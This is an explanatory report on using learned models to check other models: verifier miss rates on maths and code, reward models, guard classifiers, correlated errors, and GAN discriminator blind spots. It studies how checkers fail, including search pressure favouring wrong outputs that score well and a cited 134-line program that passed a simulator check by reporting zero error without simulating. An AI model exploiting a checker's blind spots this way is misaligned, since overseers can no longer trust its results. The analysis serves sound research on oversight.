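# Using one learned model to check another, and the errors both miss

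## What does it mean for one learned model to check another?

A learned model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples well enough. Many AI systems pair two such models. One produces images, answers or computer code, and the other judges the output and may score it, block it or write objections to it. The pairing appears in image generators, in the training of chatbots and in the filters that stop chatbots from giving out dangerous instructions. The judging model also learned from examples, so it can make mistakes too. When it misses an error made by the first model, it approves the bad output and lets it through.

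### A model that solves and a model that marks

Mathematics problems are the simplest case, because the right answers are known. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, gave 2,347 problems, from school arithmetic to olympiad questions, to fifteen language models (models that produce text piece by piece). They then had the same fifteen models mark the solutions. The marking model saw the problem and the proposed solution but no answer key. It wrote out its reasoning and ended with a verdict, "Correct" or "Incorrect". The researchers used the key to count the wrong verdicts.

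In this report, the worker is the model that solves a problem, and the checker is the model that marks the solution. Papers in this field also call the worker a generator, solver or policy, and the checker a verifier, discriminator or judge.

A checker can reject a correct answer, which is a false rejection, or approve a wrong one, which is a false acceptance. A false rejection is wasteful, but the worker can often produce another answer. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) reproduces a false acceptance from a test in which models checked themselves. In the problem, Sara earns $4 for each time she mows the lawn after the first four times. The wrong solution counts every mowing, so ten mowings would earn her $40 instead of $24. The checker copied the clause about the first four times word for word, marked the solution as matching it, and approved the answer.

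False rejections often have a different cause. Zhou and colleagues noticed that checkers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results. On hard problems, the checker's own solution is often the wrong one, and 39.1% of the false rejections in the hard set contained such a mistake.

The most important measure here is the conditional miss rate, the share of a worker's wrong answers that the checker accepts. It depends on both models, not just the checker. In the mathematics tests, the checker Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak worker, and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a stronger one. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of error. Weak workers contradict themselves within a solution, while strong workers miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so their wrong solutions look correct. Qwen3-32B is also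 related to its checker, which may have raised the miss rate, but nearly all the checkers in the study caught a smaller share of errors from stronger workers.

The errors that a worker makes and its checker accepts form the pair's shared blind spot.

### How a checker's verdict changes what the worker produces

Designers usually want the checker to improve outputs as well as grade them. The easiest way is to sample many outputs and keep the ones the checker scores highest. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so it can produce a hundred different solutions to the same question.

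Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) made this work early on in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Their checker was a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories or gives the probability that an input belongs to one. They trained it on solutions that they had labelled right or wrong by the final answer. For each new problem, the worker wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the checker scored highest. This improved results roughly as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size would have. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar benefit using GPT-4o, without special training, to discard solutions it judged wrong. On 181 fairly easy problems, this cut the gap between a small worker and one three times its size from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5.

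But for a 6-billion-parameter model, Cobbe and colleagues found that results improved only up to about 400 solutions per problem and then got worse. They suggest that a large enough set of solutions will include some wrong ones that happen to score very well, and picking the top score selects those. This is the effect of search pressure, which is how hard selection or training pushes the worker's outputs towards a good score from the checker. Marking one answer once involves almost no search pressure, while picking the best of 400 involves a fair amount.

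Training on the verdicts is much more involved. For each parameter, the procedure calculates how the score would change if that parameter moved slightly. The list of these slopes is called the gradient. The procedure then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that improves the score, and repeats this many thousands of times.

In reinforcement learning, the worker is called a policy. It receives a numerical reward for each output, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes the version now common for reasoning models. The worker writes a group of answers to one question, the checker gives each a 1 or a 0, and training raises the probability of the answers that beat the group's average. Gupta and Joshi observe that this method amplifies anything the checker accepts, including answers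 it accepts wrongly. If the worker writes eight answers and the checker accepts three, one of them wrongly, all three become more likely, and so does whatever tendency produced the wrong one.

In reinforcement learning, the checker passes only a number to the worker. Some designs pass more. If the output is an image, the training procedure can calculate gradients backwards through the checker to compute how each pixel should change to raise the score. The worker then trains on those gradients as well as the score, which couples the two models about as tightly as possible.

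### Why not use a rule, or a person?

Designers often use a rule where a good one exists. A short program can compare a final answer with an answer key. It will make mistakes, but mostly by rejecting correct answers, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2", which does less harm than accepting wrong ones. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi report, on a standard set of competition problems, a rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

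But most goals have no such rule. Nobody can write down in code what makes a photograph realistic, a reply helpful or a recipe harmful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and any simple formula is likely to reward behaviour that leaves the egg unscrambled.

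People can judge a system's behaviour, but not often enough to train it by reinforcement learning, which may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They trained a reward model to predict the answers, then used it to score everything else. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. A learned checker of this kind lets a small amount of human judgement cover many outputs. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the same reason for why language models are now used to mark each other, which is that they are cheap, fast and available in quantity.

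### Is judging easier than producing?

Another argument for the arrangement is that a good result can be easier to recognise than to produce. Training the backflip worked because people could recognise one without being able to program one. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, turned this into an explicit assumption that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes this assumption as the working premise of best-of-many sampling and of training on checked answers.

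Some answers are clearly easier to check than to produce. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei gives the examples of Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check, and a large website, which takes a team years to build but a visitor a few minutes to try out. *Hard2Verify* (2025) provides some evidence from harder material. Three models marked the steps of their own solutions to open-ended problems in advanced mathematics, and each agreed with the human markers on a larger share of steps than it had got right. A checker that approved every step would agree with the humans on exactly the share of steps that were right, so the result shows that the models did better than blanket approval, but does not by itself show that they catch most errors.

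Other tasks offer no such advantage. Leike and colleagues make an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer amounts to answering the question, though they add that the advantage returns if the user also asks for an explanation. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models and found that checking helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics. It helped less with general and specialist knowledge, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. On matters of taste, *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it, but that no objective measure exists to test the preference against. According to *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), picking outputs with a checker of this kind therefore raises their expected quality but guarantees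 nothing about any one of them.

Checking an answer can even be harder than producing one. When a question has many right answers, the worker needs to find only one, while the checker must be able to judge any answer, including borderline ones. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) makes this point, but adds that some large sets are still easy to check. There are infinitely many odd numbers, for example, but the last digit shows whether a number is odd. At the other extreme, it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

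The assumption that a task is easier to check than to do holds for some tasks and fails for others. Even where it holds on average, a particular worker's mistakes can be very hard to detect, so the assumption is weaker than designers need. Mathematics is among the subjects where checking works best, yet Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of a strong worker's errors in it.

### The main designs

The oldest checker design covered here is the discriminator. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) describes a generator that produces images and a discriminator that estimates whether each image is real or generated. The two are trained in alternation, so the discriminator is a co-trained checker. A fixed checker stays the same while the worker trains against it. Reward models can be either kind. Christiano and colleagues kept updating theirs on new human comparisons,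 while many later systems freeze the reward model before training the policy.

A guard classifier screens what passes between a finished chatbot and its users. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from written rules about permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained classifiers on the examples. One classifier reads the user's request. Another reads the reply as the chatbot writes it and cuts it off once the estimated harm passes a threshold. A critic writes text instead of giving a number. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained one to point out faults in code for human reviewers, but it sometimes invented faults. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Each debater checks the other, and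 the judge gives the verdict.

| Design | What the worker receives | Does the checker keep learning? | Search pressure | What ties the checker to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | A gradient | Yes, in turn with the worker | Very high: every training step follows the checker's gradient | Real examples, such as photographs |
| Reward model or model judge | A score | Sometimes; many systems freeze it | High in reinforcement learning, lower when picking the best of a few samples | Human comparisons or known answers in its training data; for an untrained judge, only its general knowledge and instructions |
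| Guard classifier | A veto | Only when the developer retrains it | Low from the chatbot, high from users looking for a way past | Written rules, and examples that a model wrote from them |
| Critic | Text | Usually not during use | Low if a person reads the criticism once, higher if the worker trains on it | Human feedback on earlier criticisms, and the reader's own checking |
| Debate | Opposing arguments, then a verdict | Debaters may train against each other; the judge may stay fixed | Low in a single debate, high if debaters train to win | The judge's ability to test what the debaters assert |

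The last column of the table shows outside evidence, which is information about correctness that comes from neither model, such as a measurement, the result of running a program, a proof or an expert's label. Every design in the table uses some, but usually before the worker has produced the outputs being checked, so the checker must extrapolate to those outputs. For example, a discriminator trained on a million photographs has learned what photographs look like, but not necessarily how to tell whether the scene in a new one could exist.

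High accuracy also doesn't show that a checker catches errors. If a worker answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, a checker that approves every answer is 95% accurate but catches none of the five errors. Using one model to check another makes sense only if the two fail on different outputs, and Gorbett and colleagues say that almost nobody tests whether they do. Evaluating a given pair therefore requires measuring how often the checker accepts that particular worker's errors.

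## When does a second model's approval add no information?

A checker's approval adds no information when the checker is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. Even a checker with a good overall record can be almost this uninformative about a particular model's answers if the two models tend to go wrong on the same cases.

### The joint error rate

Suppose a worker and a checker each read the same 1,000 false claims and decide whether each is true. The worker wrongly accepts 100 of them (10%) and the checker wrongly accepts 50 (5%). The number that matters is how many claims both accept, because neither model flags those, and the two error rates alone don't determine it. Gorbett and colleagues call such a joint error false agreement and derive its rate from the two error rates and the correlation between the errors.

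Let E₁ equal 1 when the worker wrongly accepts a claim and 0 when it does not, and let E₂ do the same for the checker. Their averages are the error rates p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ equals 1 only when both models are wrong, so its average is the joint error rate. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is the joint error rate minus p₁p₂. The correlation ρ is that covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and a quantity that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives:

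joint error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1−p₁)) · √(p₂(1−p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap that chance alone would produce. With error rates of 10% and 5%, it is 0.5%, or 5 claims in the 1,000. The rest of the formula is the overlap due to correlation. At ρ = 0.3, close to the averages Gorbett and colleagues measured between language models, correlation adds almost two percentage points. This brings the joint error rate to about 2.5%, five times what it would be if the errors were independent.

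The error rates also set limits on the overlap, known as the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, p₁+p₂−1) ≤ joint error rate ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The two models cannot share more errors than the more accurate one makes, so the joint rate here is at most 5%. The lower limit is above zero only when the two error rates add up to more than 100%, so it matters only for very poor models. For example, if the models accepted 60% and 70% of the false claims, they would both accept at least 30% of them.

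The conditional miss rate is the joint error rate divided by the worker's error rate. The table shows this rate for the same two models in both roles.

| Overlap between the errors | Joint error rate | Conditional miss rate, 10% model as worker | Conditional miss rate, 5% model as worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Independent | 0.5% | 5% | 10% |
| ρ = 0.3 | 2.5% | 25% | 49% |
| As large as possible | 5% | 50% | 100% |

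With the 10% model as worker, the checker rejects 95% of the false claims in every row, but the share of the worker's errors it misses ranges from none to half. A designer therefore cannot tell from the checker's accuracy how good a check it provides. With the roles reversed, the checker rejects 90% of the false claims, but in the bottom row it approves every mistake the worker makes.

The same correlation also does more harm when the worker is more accurate. If the worker accepts only 1% of the false claims, while the checker still accepts 5% and ρ stays at 0.3, the conditional miss rate rises to 70%. The checker then misses most of the few errors the worker makes.

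A more accurate checker can be the better choice even if its errors are more correlated with the worker's. Suppose the worker is wrong 10% of the time. A checker that accepts 30% of false claims, with errors independent of the worker's, leaves a joint error rate of 3%. A checker with a 5% error rate and a correlation of 0.3 leaves 2.5%.

These figures come from two models reading a fixed list of claims. Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may correlate more when one model judges text the other wrote.

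### Trying again until the checker accepts

A useful checker must also accept right answers, so the value of its approval depends on its acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers. Suppose a worker answers a question correctly 30% of the time, or odds of 3 to 7, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The checker is 18 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, so its approval multiplies the odds by 18, to 54 to 7. An accepted answer is therefore right about 89% of the time.

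If the checker accepts wrong answers as often as right ones, its approval doesn't change the odds that an answer is right. If it accepts wrong answers more often, its approval is a reason to doubt the answer.

Letting the worker keep answering until the checker accepts something does not raise the 88%. Each attempt has a 27% chance of producing a right answer that passes, a 3.5% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes, and a 69.5% chance of being rejected. A rejection puts the process back where it started, so the answer that finally passes is right with probability 27 / (27 + 3.5), which is the same 88%, however many attempts the designer allows. Extra attempts only raise the chance that some answer passes, from 30.5% with one attempt to 97% with ten.

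The ceiling depends heavily on how often the checker accepts wrong answers. If it accepts 20% of them instead of 5%, only about 66% of accepted answers are right. Hard problems lower the ceiling further. Suppose the worker solves a problem 1% of the time, so the odds that an answer is right start at 1 to 99. Approval from the checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers still multiplies those odds by 18, but only about 15% of accepted answers are right. The worker needs 17 attempts on average to get an answer accepted, and that answer is usually wrong.

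Real workloads mix easy and hard problems, so extra attempts can lower the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose half the problems are of the 30% kind and half of the 1% kind. With one attempt each, 77% of the accepted answers are right, because most of them come from the easier problems. With unlimited attempts, every problem eventually gets an accepted answer, but only 52% of those answers are right. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, it is best here to stop after six attempts.

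Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in computer code. Their checkers were unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. These aren't learned models, but they also pass some incorrect programs. For each task in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, the researchers drew at least 200 programs from each model. They kept the programs that passed HumanEval's ordinary tests, then ran them on a much larger set of hidden tests. One exercise was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

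Weaker models produced more of these false acceptances. For some of them, the programs that passed were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, so they could not have matched its accuracy with any number of attempts. The share of false acceptances also rose with the number of attempts, because the easy tasks were solved early and the hard ones remained. When the penalty for a false acceptance was four times the reward for a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models that Stroebl and colleagues plotted, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

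Their experiments covered only short programming tasks, and much of the difference between models came from tasks with especially poor tests. For some models, false acceptances rose only slowly with more attempts, and the researchers could not explain why. The ceiling follows from arithmetic, though, and applies to any checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers. It disappears only if the checker never accepts one, as with software that checks formal proofs.

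Later work suggests that carefully built checks can err mostly by rejecting correct work, which does little to lower the ceiling. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) audited the automatic checks for 23 software tasks and found 28 defects. Of these, 24 made the checks reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. But even one bad check can let a program pass without doing the task. The researchers showed that a 134-line program could get full marks on a fluid simulator task without simulating anything. It copied formulas from the task description and reported its own error measure as zero.

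All these calculations treat the checker's acceptance rates as fixed, but training the worker on the checker's verdicts can raise the rate of false acceptances.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers ran into shared errors decades before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, but its cost mostly confined it to safety-critical systems until language models made extra versions cheap to produce.

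The expected benefit came from assuming that separately written programs fail independently. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether independently written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 acceptance tests, because a shared set might have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then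 ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 inputs with shared failures. The probability of so large a gap arising by chance is negligible.

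The shared faults were mistakes that a competent person could easily make. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is sound in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounded numbers. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot 180 degrees. The common failures involved programs from both universities, so local teaching does not explain them. The programmer with the most experience of this type of software also shared several faults with others.

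Supporters of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, objected that the experiment had used a casual development process, student programmers, a small problem and too few acceptance tests. They also pointed to their own study of six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson (1990) argued that counting identical faults does not measure what matters, because a voting system compares outputs, and different faults can make programs fail on the same input. In their own programs, faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the code had often caused such shared failures. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for independence. They also argued that its detailed specification had dictated much of the design,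 which left the programs little room to differ.

The reply comes from one side of the dispute, but it also reports a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. The group used a development method close to the critics' own, tested 20 programs on 921,000 inputs, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. This result is stronger evidence than either side's arguments about method. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied, which was only a few hundred lines long.

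Extra versions did improve reliability on average in the 1986 experiment. According to the figures in the reply, a single version failed on about 700 inputs per million, while an average group of three, voting by majority, failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed on roughly one. In the NASA experiment, voting cut failures from 6,000 per million to 200. These are averages, though, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that some groups of three in the 1986 experiment were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

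### Why separate work still fails together

The students had not copied from each other, so their common failures had some other cause. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown that such failures can occur just because some inputs are harder than others.

Imagine every program that programmers might write for one specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it. This is the input's difficulty. Now pick two programs at random, with no connection between them. On a given input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs, the joint failure rate is the average of θ², which is always equal to:

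(average of θ)² + variance of θ

Two programs written in complete isolation will, on average, fail together more often than if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder than others. If failures were independent, both programs would fail with probability equal to the square of the average failure probability. The actual probability is higher by the variance of the failure probability across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

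Two programs can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which 99% of the inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the rest causes between 10% and 70% of programs to fail. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two such programs would both fail on about 0.003% of inputs, but they actually both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as many. The second program therefore fails on 64% of the inputs that the first gets wrong (the conditional miss rate), even though it is right on more than 99% of all inputs.

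Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how shared difficulty affects voting. In one example, with a distribution of difficulty they thought realistic, it takes seventeen versions to bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent. Voting can even make things worse. If 60% of all possible programs fail on some input, a larger panel is more likely to get that input wrong, because the failing programs are more likely to be in the majority.

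The only remedy within this model is to make the difficulty of different inputs more even. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs written by different methods, for example in different programming languages or with different ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B. The joint failure rate for one program of each kind is:

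(average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of input, and programs written by method A fail on 40% of the first kind and 60% of the second. Two such programs fail together 26% of the time, compared with 25% if their failures were independent. If programs written by method B fail on 60% of the first kind and 40% of the second, a program from A and a program from B fail together 24% of the time. Littlewood and Miller therefore conclude that, in theory, using different methods can do better than independence. But hard inputs are often hard for every method, and then the covariance is positive.

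Both models describe averages over programs that somebody might have written, so a particular pair may share none of their failures or nearly all of them. Estimating the difficulty of each input for a new system is also practically impossible, because it would take many separately written versions. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the only safe course is to measure the combined system directly.

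Two learned models trained on entirely separate data could likewise share errors on hard questions, so using a checker from a different developer is little guarantee that it will catch the first model's errors. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes a small test with coding agents, which are language models that write and run software with little supervision. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three programs and compared the tests written by the agent that had built each program with tests written by a separate verifier. The verifier worked from the specification, without the builder's conversation or tests, and caught more of the faults, though it occasionally expected a wrong result. Using another company's model as the verifier did not increase the number of faults caught.

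## What does a GAN's discriminator fail to see?

The 27 missile programs shared errors even though their programmers worked separately, whereas the generator and discriminator of a generative adversarial network (GAN) train together. Goodfellow and colleagues showed in 2014 that an ideal discriminator would force the generator to match its training data exactly. Real discriminators fall well short of that ideal, and researchers have measured several kinds of error they miss.

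### The objective and the training loop

The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D gives any image x a score D(x) between 0 and 1, which is its estimate of the probability that x is real. Both train on the same quantity:

V = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images

Training the discriminator raises V by pushing the scores of real images towards 1 and those of generated images towards 0. The generator affects only the second term, so training it lowers V by making its images score higher. This is called a minimax game because the generator is trained to minimise the same value that the discriminator is trained to maximise.

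Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. The training procedure first adjusts the discriminator's parameters to better separate a batch of real images from a batch of generated ones. It then holds the discriminator fixed, generates a new batch, backpropagates gradients through the discriminator into the generator, and adjusts the generator's parameters. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. Early in training, the generated images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) notes that it works better in practice to train the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead of minimising log(1 − D(G(z))).

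The best possible discriminator has a simple formula. Let p_data(x) be the probability density of image x among real images, and p_g(x) its density among generated ones. The image then contributes p_data(x) · log D(x) + p_g(x) · log(1 − D(x)) to V. Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives:

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

Suppose half the real pictures show cats and half show dogs, while the generator draws both perfectly but makes 90% cats. The best discriminator gives every cat a score of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or 0.36, and every dog 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83. Because dogs score higher, training pushes the generator to make more of them. It stops pushing only when the proportions match and every image scores 0.5.

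The general proof works the same way. When the discriminator is D*, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best by copying the real distribution exactly. But the proof assumes that the generator and discriminator can each be any function. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the usual convergence guarantees fail when both are neural networks, so alternating updates may never reach that solution.

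### Why a finite discriminator accepts too little variety

The ideal discriminator scores one image at a time, yet it still detects when a generator makes too few dogs, because each score reflects how common that image is among the real images and among the generated ones. This requires an accurate figure for every possible image, which no network of limited size can hold. In practice, a discriminator learns roughly what real images look like, so it may give a good picture of a cat a high score no matter how many near-identical cats the generator makes. Researchers call the resulting loss of variety mode collapse, where a mode is a cluster of similar images in the data.

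Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, worked out how little variety can satisfy a discriminator with p parameters. Imagine a generator that produces only m different images, all drawn at random from the real distribution. Any given discriminator's average score on those m images will be close to its average on all real images, just as a random poll comes close to the result for the whole electorate. A discriminator with p parameters has a limited number of meaningfully different settings. If m is large enough, the two averages are therefore close for every setting at once, and no amount of training can separate the m images from reality by more than a small margin ε. Up to a constant and some technical terms, the required number is:

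m ≈ p · log p / ε²

For a discriminator with a million parameters and a margin of 0.1, this comes to about 1.4 billion images if the constant is 1. The number grows only slightly faster than the discriminator's parameter count, whereas the number of modes in real data can grow exponentially with the number of pixels.

More real images do not help the discriminator, because its size limits what it can detect. But an unlimited discriminator with a finite training set could memorise the real images and reject everything else, including new photographs. Arora and colleagues prove that even for a simple bell-curve distribution in many dimensions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distribution and a sample of any practical size is at its maximum. The 2014 proof therefore needs unlimited examples as well as an unlimited discriminator.

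This theorem shows that a generator with little variety could satisfy its discriminator. It does not show that training produces such generators.

### Counting a generator's images

To find out, Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, needed to estimate how many different images a trained generator makes. Nobody can sort through hundreds of thousands of pictures by eye, so they used the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is just over 50%, because 23 people form 253 pairs. In the same way, a generator with N equally likely images will probably repeat itself within roughly √N samples. Their test has four steps:

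1. Generate a batch of s images.
2. Use a program to pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Look at those pairs and decide whether any are near-duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches to find the size at which about half contain a duplicate, and take s² as the estimate of N.

For one generator of faces, about half of batches of roughly 400 images contained a duplicate. A batch of 400 contains 79,800 pairs, and squaring the batch size gives a rough estimate of 160,000 distinct faces. A more exact formula puts the chance of a duplicate at about 1 − e^(−s²/2N), where s is the batch size and N is the number of distinct faces. This gives an N of about 115,000. The formula also predicts duplicates in 83% of batches of 640, and Arora and Zhang found them in 90%.

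They tested three designs on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and one on CIFAR-10, which has 6,000 small images in each of ten classes.

| Generator | What it draws | Batch size with an even chance of a duplicate | Estimated number of different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, an early standard design | Faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| MIX+DCGAN, a mixture of three DCGANs | Faces | 400 | 160,000 |
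| ALI, which also learns to map images back to random numbers | Faces | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Cars; frogs | 50 | 2,500 |
| Stacked GAN | Cats; trucks | 100 | 10,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Horses | 200 | 40,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Dogs | 300 | 90,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Aeroplanes; birds; deer; ships | 500 | 250,000 |

DCGAN thus produced fewer different faces than its training set contained. The training images closest to the duplicates looked clearly different from them, so it had not simply memorised the set. Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight sizes. The variety of faces grew roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. This is broadly consistent with the theorem, though they call the experiment a crude first test.

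The estimates assume that all of a generator's images are about equally likely. If one image made up 10% of the output, small batches would contain duplicates however varied the rest was, but Arora and Zhang count such uneven output as a failure of training too. The test also needs sharp pictures. It was inconclusive on bedroom images, partly because about 5% of the generated ones contained the same noise pattern.

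### Can a better discriminator guarantee variety?

The theorem allows for a generator that can output any list of m images, but a particular generator network may be unable to. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (Bai, Ma and Risteski, 2019) therefore designs discriminators for particular families of generators. Such a discriminator only has to distinguish between the distributions that its family of generators can produce.

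A one-layer discriminator is enough for bell-curve distributions. For generators that are invertible neural networks, meaning that each output can come from only one input, Bai and colleagues constructed a discriminator with one more layer than the generator. They proved that if the best discriminator of this kind measures only a small gap between real and generated data, the Wasserstein distance between them is also small. This distance is how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, so the best discriminator would detect a generator that had dropped many well-separated modes. The number of training examples required is also manageable.

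These proofs settle the question in principle, but they mostly assume that the generator's family can represent the real data exactly and that training finds a solution with a small gap. The experiments used synthetic data. Bai and colleagues suspect that collapse in practice comes more from poor optimisation than from the discriminator's size. A well-trained new discriminator can often tell a finished GAN's images from real ones, which suggests that the original discriminator was not close to optimal. If they are right, a better-trained discriminator of the same size could catch some of the errors that both models miss.

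### Objects that never appear

Counting the different images a GAN produces does not reveal what is missing from them. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for missing objects with a segmentation network, which labels every pixel with one of 336 classes such as "bed" or "person". They ran it on 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones and compared the area each class covered.

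A generator trained on photographs of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. For bedrooms, Bau and colleagues gave three GANs a single score each for how much the object areas in their images differed from those in real photographs, where lower is better. WGAN-GP scored 428.4, Progressive GAN 85.2 and StyleGAN, the newest of them, 22.6. Even StyleGAN made too few doors, wardrobes and people. Two separate samples of real bedrooms differed only slightly, so chance does not explain the gaps.

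The researchers then took real photographs containing the missing objects and searched for the closest image that the later layers of the generator could produce. Those layers can produce any image the whole generator can, so anything they cannot reproduce, the generator cannot either. In the reconstructions, large human figures were absent rather than blurred or deformed, and the generator had filled the space with plausible background.

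A discriminator that scores single images gives the generator little reason to correct this omission. A church with nobody outside it is a believable photograph, whereas a badly drawn person would show that the image is fake. The generator can therefore score better by leaving people out than by drawing them poorly. The area measurements depend on a third learned model, which might mislabel generated images, but anyone who compares the photographs with their reconstructions can also see that people are missing.

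### Artefacts in fine detail

Other errors appear in almost every generated image, but are too faint for people to notice. An image's frequency spectrum measures how much of the image is gradual change (low frequencies) and how much is fine detail (high frequencies). In *Watch your Up-Convolution*, Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020) reduced each image to a curve of strength against frequency and trained a simple classifier on the curves. After training on 800 high-resolution pictures of faces, the classifier correctly identified all of the other 200 as real or generated. It also reached 100% accuracy on smaller pictures of faces from four kinds of GAN, but only 85% on single frames of manipulated video.

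They traced the artefacts to the way generators enlarge images. A generator starts with a small grid of numbers and repeatedly doubles its size. Some designs put zeros between the existing values, which creates false copies of the pattern at high frequencies. Others fill the gaps with averages, which removes real detail. Later layers could in principle correct either error, and they largely did so when Durall and colleagues used larger filters and added a penalty for a wrong spectrum. Training against the usual discriminator evidently had not been enough to correct these errors.

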